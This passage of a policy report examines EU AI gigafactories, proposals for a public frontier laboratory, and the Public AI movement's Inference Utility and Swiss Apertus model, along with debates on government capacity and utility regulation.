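The actual requirement is much lower. EuroHPC counts capacity in H100-equivalents, so 40,000 of these faster chips would be enough for a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It also requires only 75,000 at each of the four medium sites. The totals in the table are therefore minimums. Consortia may build more, but they will get no extra EU money.

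| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, 2025 | about 5,000 |
| Seven gigafactories, first phase | 220,000 |
| Seven gigafactories, after expansion | 600,000 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | about 1,740,000 |

The full programme would have 120 times the computing capacity of the American pilot and about a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The first phase, the only one with firm EU funding, would have about an eighth of what OpenAI was using. A large site could open with as few as 40,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of what xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. The computers at all seven finished sites would need at least 930 megawatts, roughly as much as one large American data centre.

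The money also looks small next to private spending. The public contribution of €10 billion, or $11.4 billion, is slightly more than the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the €1 billion that the EU has committed would cover about ten days of Anthropic's spending, and the Centre for Future Generations' proposed budget, which looked ambitious in 2024, would cover about a year.

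Supporters of a public laboratory reasonably answer that it doesn't need to match a company that also serves millions of customers. Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a competitive model with relatively few resources, and argue that new training methods give newcomers a chance to compete. A finished site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, running for 100 days at 40% of its peak, could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, which is some 35 times as many as were used to train GPT-4 and enough to train a strong model.

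If the laboratory divided its compute between experiments and final training runs as OpenAI did in 2024, the experiments would occupy the whole site for another two and a half years, unless it copied published methods and accepted staying behind the frontier.

So the sum is large enough to build a capable model that trails the frontier, provided that one laboratory gets most of it. The Commission instead plans to spread the machines over seven sites and sell most of their time to many customers. This could still give European firms and public offices more computing power, but it is a poor way to build a frontier model.

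### American chips and American customers

American companies will design nearly everything inside a gigafactory that matters for AI. El Derecho reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware, as part of a trade deal with the United States. Such letters rarely bind a supplier, and tying them to a trade deal makes Europe's chip supply depend partly on its relations with the US government.

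Chips already installed in Barcelona would keep working if those relations soured, but the next purchase would be at risk, and the gigafactories' planned expansion depends on it. EuroHPC encourages bidders to add European chips by the time of that purchase but doesn't require it. It is firmer about software and expects each site to run a European-controlled system within four years of opening, though most of the five years of public payments will have passed by then.

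A gigafactory's customers may matter as much as its chips. In March 2026 the German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband (2026), asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler had a dominant position. EuroHPC met this request only in part. It requires the organisation that leads each bid to be under European control, but lets hyperscalers rent large amounts of capacity and resell it. Their services need not meet the site's sovereignty conditions, although the rules on screening users still apply.

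*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, explains why this is likely. A consortium has to show investors and EuroHPC that it can sell the capacity the public sector doesn't buy, and the customers with enough demand will probably include the American companies Europe wants to depend on less. Bidders must present a plan to attract more European customers over time, but they propose the timetable themselves.

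A gigafactory that sold most of its capacity to Microsoft would still give public users their guaranteed share at prices fixed in advance, but it would also have used public money to reduce the risk of building a data centre for Microsoft. EuroHPC could prevent this by capping the capacity any one hyperscaler may rent. Some sites might then fail to find enough customers, which would suggest that Europe had planned more capacity than its own firms want.

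### Concentration in the hands of a state

A public frontier laboratory could also become a new concentration of power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought examined a more extreme case, merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed the merger, mainly because a single project would face fewer rivals and fewer checks on its power. They were unsure whether it would calm or worsen the race with China.

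Unlike that project, a CERN for AI would add a developer and leave the existing ones in place. This would spread control across more developers worldwide, but it could concentrate control within Europe if governments steered all their funds, chips and contracts to one laboratory and private rivals such as France's Mistral could not keep up.

CERN's physicists publish their results, but Juijn and colleagues want their AI laboratory to have several levels of security and to release models only when doing so is judged responsible. These precautions are sensible for a model that could help someone attack computer networks, though they would also make it harder for citizens to find out what the laboratory was doing. The boards that Petropoulos and colleagues propose could act as a check only if they could see the secret work.

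The effect on an AI race is harder to judge. A laboratory without investors has less reason to rush a release, and both reports make trustworthy AI its central mission. But they also recommend the project as a way to strengthen Europe's security, including in cyberwarfare. Governments that see the laboratory as a security project may push it to keep up with rivals. A laboratory no larger than the projects Europe has funded so far would be unlikely to make OpenAI or Anthropic move faster.

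That reassurance depends on the project staying small. A budget large enough to catch the leading companies would make the laboratory more powerful and give other governments more reason to respond. Before committing that money, the member countries would do best to agree on who may inspect the models, who may use them and who can stop a training run, because once the laboratory succeeds, its managers and sponsors will have reasons to resist new limits.

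## AI as a public service: the Public AI movement and its models

Public compute and laboratories mainly help people who build AI models. Almost everyone else uses AI as a finished product, such as a chatbot or an assistant inside office software, on terms that a company sets. A country could have plenty of public compute but only private AI for its citizens to use. The Public AI movement wants models, and the services that run them, to be public too.

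*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) makes the technical case for public AI. A model's published weights (its parameters) are of no use until somebody runs them. That takes chips around the clock, further training so that the model follows instructions, software that connects it to search and other tools, and people to keep everything working. Funders sometimes pay for training but rarely for inference, which is running the trained model. Whoever runs a popular service also collects its users' questions, which help to improve the next model. Open models lose much of this data because it is scattered among separate hosts.

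Access to a private model can also end suddenly. In *Mozilla President*, Surman (2026) recalls the alarm among governments and companies abroad when the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos model. More public GPUs would not have helped them without a good model to run.

### From a public option to a movement

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders appear to have coined the phrase "Public AI" in a June 2023 essay. The Public AI Network, a coalition that Schneier contributes to, credits them in its August 2024 white paper, *Public AI*.

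In Inside AI Policy's *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation*, Schneier proposes a public option, in which a public agency would offer language models to everyone, much as governments provide roads and a postal service. The government would not have to own the whole supply chain. A decent public model would set a standard that private services had to beat, and the public would have a say in decisions that companies now make privately, such as whether to train on copyrighted work.

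In its white paper, the Network turned this into three requirements: access for free or at cost, ultimate public control, and funding that keeps the system public permanently. The last requirement responds to platforms such as Twitter and Reddit, where users spent years building what looked like a commons until the owners needed a return on their investment. The Network thinks public ownership is the simplest safeguard but may not be feasible everywhere. It also accepts philanthropic money and partnerships with companies, if the funders can't later take control.

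Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024) a month later. The paper calls for a parallel set of AI projects that can run on non-commercial incentives and build on one another's open work. Mozilla's conditions are public goods, public orientation (attention to people the market serves badly) and public use. Mozilla is warier of the state than the other groups are, and wants neither governments nor big technology companies to be able to decide AI's future alone.

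The 2025 Bertelsmann white paper, also called *Public AI* and supported by the think tank Open Future, tried to combine these ideas. It assesses whether AI has public attributes (such as openness), serves public functions and is under public control. The state can exercise this control by directing the owners, without owning anything itself. It ranks projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness", from level one, which includes PyTorch, a free software library that Meta released, to level six, which includes Alia, a Spanish model that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained on its own public machine.

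OLMo, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is on level five because the institute trained it on Google's computers. Schneier adds in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the institute is not under public control; a non-profit can publish everything it makes and still answer only to its own board.

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) propose the largest role for the state. The US government would own and run data centres, organise public data, train models and hire the staff for this work. It would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities.

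| Proposal | What makes AI public | Who should own or run it | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | Universal access and public input | A public agency, which need not own the supply chain | An open platform for others to build on |
| Public AI Network | Access, accountability and permanence | The state where feasible, otherwise bodies that investors can't capture | Useful but insufficient |
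| Mozilla | Public goods, orientation and use | A mix of non-profits, companies and public bodies | The basis of the whole effort |
| Bertelsmann and Open Future | Public attributes, functions and control | Anyone, under public control | At least one fully open model near the frontier |
| Vanderbilt | Public provision plus utility-style rules | The state | Left aside |

Ownership also determines who can end a project. Mozilla's approach depends on donors and volunteers staying interested, and Vanderbilt's depends on Congress passing a budget.

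"An Airbus for AI" (September 2025) is the movement's proposal for reaching the frontier. Public AI, the non-profit that runs the service described below, summarises it as a frontier laboratory built from existing national laboratories and leading national companies. Airbus began when European aircraft makers pooled their work to compete with American ones. Tan and colleagues describe a federation of national bodies, each organised as a public utility. It could start sooner than a CERN for AI because the teams already exist. But those teams mostly build models for their own languages, and a joint model would require some governments to spend less on their own.

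### How the Inference Utility answers a question

The movement's main working service is the Public AI Inference Utility, which opened in September 2025. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), national supercomputing centres can train good models but are not set up to serve the public day and night. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, explain how the service runs Apertus, a Swiss public model, at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) site in Zurich:

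1. A user types a question into a chat page built with open-source software. Developers can connect their own programs through an API. An Amazon firewall screens both routes.
2. Amazon's login service checks who the user is.
3. A routing program sends the question to one of the servers running the model. The small version of Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, runs on ordinary Intel processors, and the large one, with 70 billion, needs GPUs.
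4. vLLM, an open-source program, runs the model and produces the answer. An Amazon filter blocks prohibited topics.
5. The answer returns to the chat page. By default, the non-profit doesn't share the conversation or use it for training.

When the servers in Zurich are busy, the Utility can send questions elsewhere, for example to the cloud company Exoscale in Austria or the public supercomputing centre in Jülich, Germany. Other suppliers include AI Singapore, Australia's National Computational Infrastructure and the British company Cudo Compute.

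Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* reports that the partners set aside more than 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters for the first month, equivalent to about 160 GPUs running continuously. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) values AWS's share at about $124,000 in credits for 24 GPUs over three months, or roughly $2.40 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the first month's allocation was worth around $270,000. Running a mid-sized model for a modest audience is cheap compared with training a frontier model.

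Public AI still has a modest audience. It counted more than 15,000 users in the first week, and Jourdan and colleagues report thousands a day by June 2026. They work for AWS, Intel and the Utility, so they have reason to present the service favorably, but even their figure is tiny compared with ChatGPT's.

### Who pays

Donated GPU time and advertising subsidies support free access. The non-profit hopes governments will eventually provide stable funding, and it plans paid tiers. Public AI's *About us* page lists Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as the team's funders.

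The Utility does well on the Network's own requirement of access but badly on its requirement of permanence. AWS's launch credits covered three months, after which the Utility began to use Intel-backed machines at the same Amazon site. Those machines now also host Alia and EuroLLM, a European model. The Utility could move to another supplier more easily than most services, because its main software is open source and it already uses several hosts. It would still have to replace Amazon's login, storage and filtering, and find another donor.

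Mozilla also makes open-source tools for AI developers, runs a venture fund for what it considers responsible technology companies, and gives grants through its foundation. Surman, its president, now hopes a coalition of "middle powers" such as Canada and the EU will build open-source AI together. He cites Canada's national AI strategy and a new British fund for open-source developers. Governments are now more central to Mozilla's plans than they were in 2024.

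The French government and its partners launched Current AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to fund AI in the public interest, with $400 million in commitments. Its backers include Google, Salesforce and philanthropic foundations such as MacArthur. The $400 million would cover the Inference Utility's costs for more than a century at the rate of its first month, so it could easily sustain several public services, but not a frontier laboratory. Google's involvement also raises the problem that NAIRR has with its corporate donors, since a company can stop supporting public AI once it threatens the company's own products.

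### Apertus, a fully open model

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on Alps, the centre's machine in Lugano, and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (2026), the project's research paper, reports 15 trillion tokens of training text in about 1,800 languages, around 40% of it non-English.

Anyone can download the model's weights, as with Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. The team also publishes the datasets, training recipes, source code, logs, and copies of the model saved partway through training, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). With these, outsiders can check whether a particular text was in the training data, or repeat part of the training with a change to see its effect. The team used a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat its sources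 word for word.

Because of this openness, the developers used only public data that they could document and that met copyright requirements, while private competitors can use licensed or secret collections. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo (*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*) that leaving out data to meet such requirements weakens a model's general abilities.

Compute also limited Apertus. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the model's 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens required about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is less than two-thirds of what Juijn and colleagues estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier. Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at the Swiss AI company Artificialy, estimates that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This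 is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with the gap in compute.

Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The team trained the existing large model on 2 trillion more tokens and the small one on 4 trillion more. Apertus can now interpret images, work through a problem before answering, and take in about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before. It remains weak at tasks that require several independent steps, according to Artificialy. In the team's own published tests, the original large model was well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, the abilities on which leading companies now largely sell their models. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim is to provide trustworthy AI for others to build on, not to compete with frontier models.

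By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, Swissinfo reports. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. Neither the download count nor the deployment count measures use directly, because one developer may download a model many times and nobody has to tell the team about a deployment. The known deployments are better evidence of use because in each case somebody chose to rely on the model for a purpose.

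The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. The canton runs the service in-house, so it doesn't have to send these papers to a commercial translation provider. The company Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages, though it bases this preference on internal tests. In Basel, the news site Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

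### A public model in a city chatbot

Liip, a Zurich digital agency, has published the most detailed comparison of Apertus with a commercial model in everyday use. Its chatbot, ZüriCityGPT, answers questions about the city by retrieving passages from the official website and giving them to a language model. Liip runs one version with Apertus and another with an OpenAI model. In an eight-month trial, Liip (2026) found that Apertus 1.0 gave acceptable answers about as often as GPT-4o-mini but good ones less often.

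When version 1.5 came out, Liip compared it with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, using an automatic scorer to rate their answers to real users' questions. Faithfulness, scored up to 1, measures how closely an answer follows the retrieved sources.

| Measure | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 92% | 87% | 99% |
| Good answers | 40% | 59% | 87% |
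| Faithfulness | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

A faithfulness score of 0.56 is poor for a service that tells people where to pay their taxes. The fall in acceptable answers is less worrying, because version 1.5 more often responds that it can't find something. When asked for the mayor's name, the old version gave the previous mayor's, while version 1.5 declined to answer.

Part of the gap comes from the software around the model. The Apertus chatbot uses a different search component, which ranked statistics from 2010–2013 above the current population page. It also receives half as much retrieved text, because Apertus tokens cost Liip about four times as much as Luna's. Users asked the two systems different questions, and the results for the new models cover only two or three weeks. When Liip put the same 20 questions to both, the scores were much closer, at 4.70 and 5.15 out of 6, and 12 of the 20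 comparisons were ties.

The price may be harder to fix than the quality, because OpenAI can spread its costs over very many users. A city that pays four times as much per token needs a good reason. Confidentiality may be reason enough for migration files, but it is a weak argument for a chatbot that quotes public web pages. Liip has not yet used Apertus in a client project.

### Whether private open-weight models are enough

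Ticino could have run Qwen or Llama in-house instead, with the same confidentiality and probably better reasoning. Commercial hosts already offer such models cheaply. Surman cites a study by the investment firm a16z and the model marketplace OpenRouter, in which open models' share of token volume rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. The growth is real, but the share is probably lower elsewhere, because developers who shop on a marketplace can switch models more easily than office workers who use whatever their employer has bought.

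Tan and colleagues reply that Meta could stop publishing new versions of Llama or tighten its licence, which they say already lets Meta revoke permission. Their figures from May 2025 show how much more often company models are downloaded. One small Llama model had 6 million downloads a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and 29,000 for a version of OLMo. Apertus's four million downloads in a year average about 330,000 a month.

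Private open-weight models are good enough for most current tasks, and a public body that ignored them would waste money. A fully open public model is worth having for needs that private models serve badly. Researchers who need to know exactly what a model was trained on can't use Qwen, and few companies will put effort into supporting Romansh. AI Singapore adapted both Apertus and other organisations' models for its Southeast Asian language project, which suggests that the two kinds complement each other. Apertus is also a fallback in case companies stop publishing their weights, provided that the Swiss team keeps training new versions.

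### Whether governments can keep up

Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers and now works in commercial AI infrastructure, thinks public bodies cannot compete with industry. His *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) answers the Vanderbilt paper almost line by line. His main objection is that the government would struggle to hire and keep AI specialists. They can earn far more in companies, and the government would have to pay some of them more than the US president. He argues that money alone wouldn't keep them, because agencies decide slowly and by consensus. He also warns that a data centre full of expensive GPUs could stand idle if Congress failed to pass a budget, and he doubts that any government supercomputer could train a trillion-parameter model to completion.

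Sitaraman and Pascal argue that public AI would complement private AI. They see the need to hire many technologists as an advantage, because outsourcing has left the government unable to judge what it buys. Tan and colleagues point to GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public successes. Lockwood answers that governments have led where there was no commercial interest, whereas AI is already part of profitable products. His argument is stronger. The historical examples show that public bodies can do difficult things, but none of those projects had to compete with Google's salaries to hire staff.

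Apertus is evidence for both sides. Public universities recruited a capable team, trained a 70-billion-parameter model and released an update within a year. But the model is far smaller than the trillion parameters Lockwood uses as a test, and it was probably two years late. In Liip's figures, the gap in good answers between the Apertus and OpenAI chatbots narrowed only from 30 percentage points to 27 after both switched to newer models. Lockwood's objection therefore seems decisive against a public rival to the best models, but much weaker against a translation service, which can be useful for years without matching them.

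He also thinks the Vanderbilt paper overlooks how well existing partnerships work. US national laboratories have long relied on contractors and technology companies for their supercomputers, and much AI software is already open source. The Inference Utility also relies on a partnership, which got it running quickly but made it dependent on Amazon.

### Regulating private providers as utilities

Some critics would rather regulate the companies than build public alternatives. Sitaraman and Pascal borrow three kinds of rule from the regulation of utilities and other infrastructure. Structural separation would stop a company from owning neighbouring layers, such as a cloud service and the models that run on it. American law similarly once kept railways out of the coal business, because a railway that owned mines could refuse to carry a competitor's coal. Non-discrimination rules would make cloud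 companies serve all customers on equal terms. Limits on foreign ownership would protect national security.

These rules would bind the private companies directly, which a small public service can't do. If Microsoft had to offer scarce chips to a university on the same terms as to OpenAI, the university would benefit even if no public data centre existed. Regulation also costs taxpayers much less than a public service.

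Lockwood doubts that it would work. Unlike a water company, which can't move its customers abroad, an AI developer can build data centres in countries with looser rules. He also thinks companies whose staff work 60-hour weeks have plenty of competition. But people can work long hours in a concentrated market too, and the OECD's figures on falling prices and new developers are better evidence for his point. His worry about companies moving has some force for a small country, which has little power over American firms, but less for the United States or the EU, whose customers the companies would not want to lose.

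As Tan and colleagues put it, regulation can curb harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee access. Even a strict non-discrimination rule would not oblige a company to support Swiss German or publish its training data. A company can also respond to regulation by withholding a product. The Public AI Network notes that Meta did this with one of its models in the EU.

This is why the Vanderbilt paper recommends both. A government that runs some AI itself learns what it costs, so it can recognise an unfair price. The rules keep the private market competitive for everything the government still has to buy. Lockwood dismisses the first claim as wishful thinking, because the government would first need the experts it can't hire. But judging a contract takes fewer and less specialised people than training a frontier model. A ministry that had run Apertus for a year would know what a translated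 page costs and how often the translation is wrong, and could use both when it next negotiates with a private supplier.
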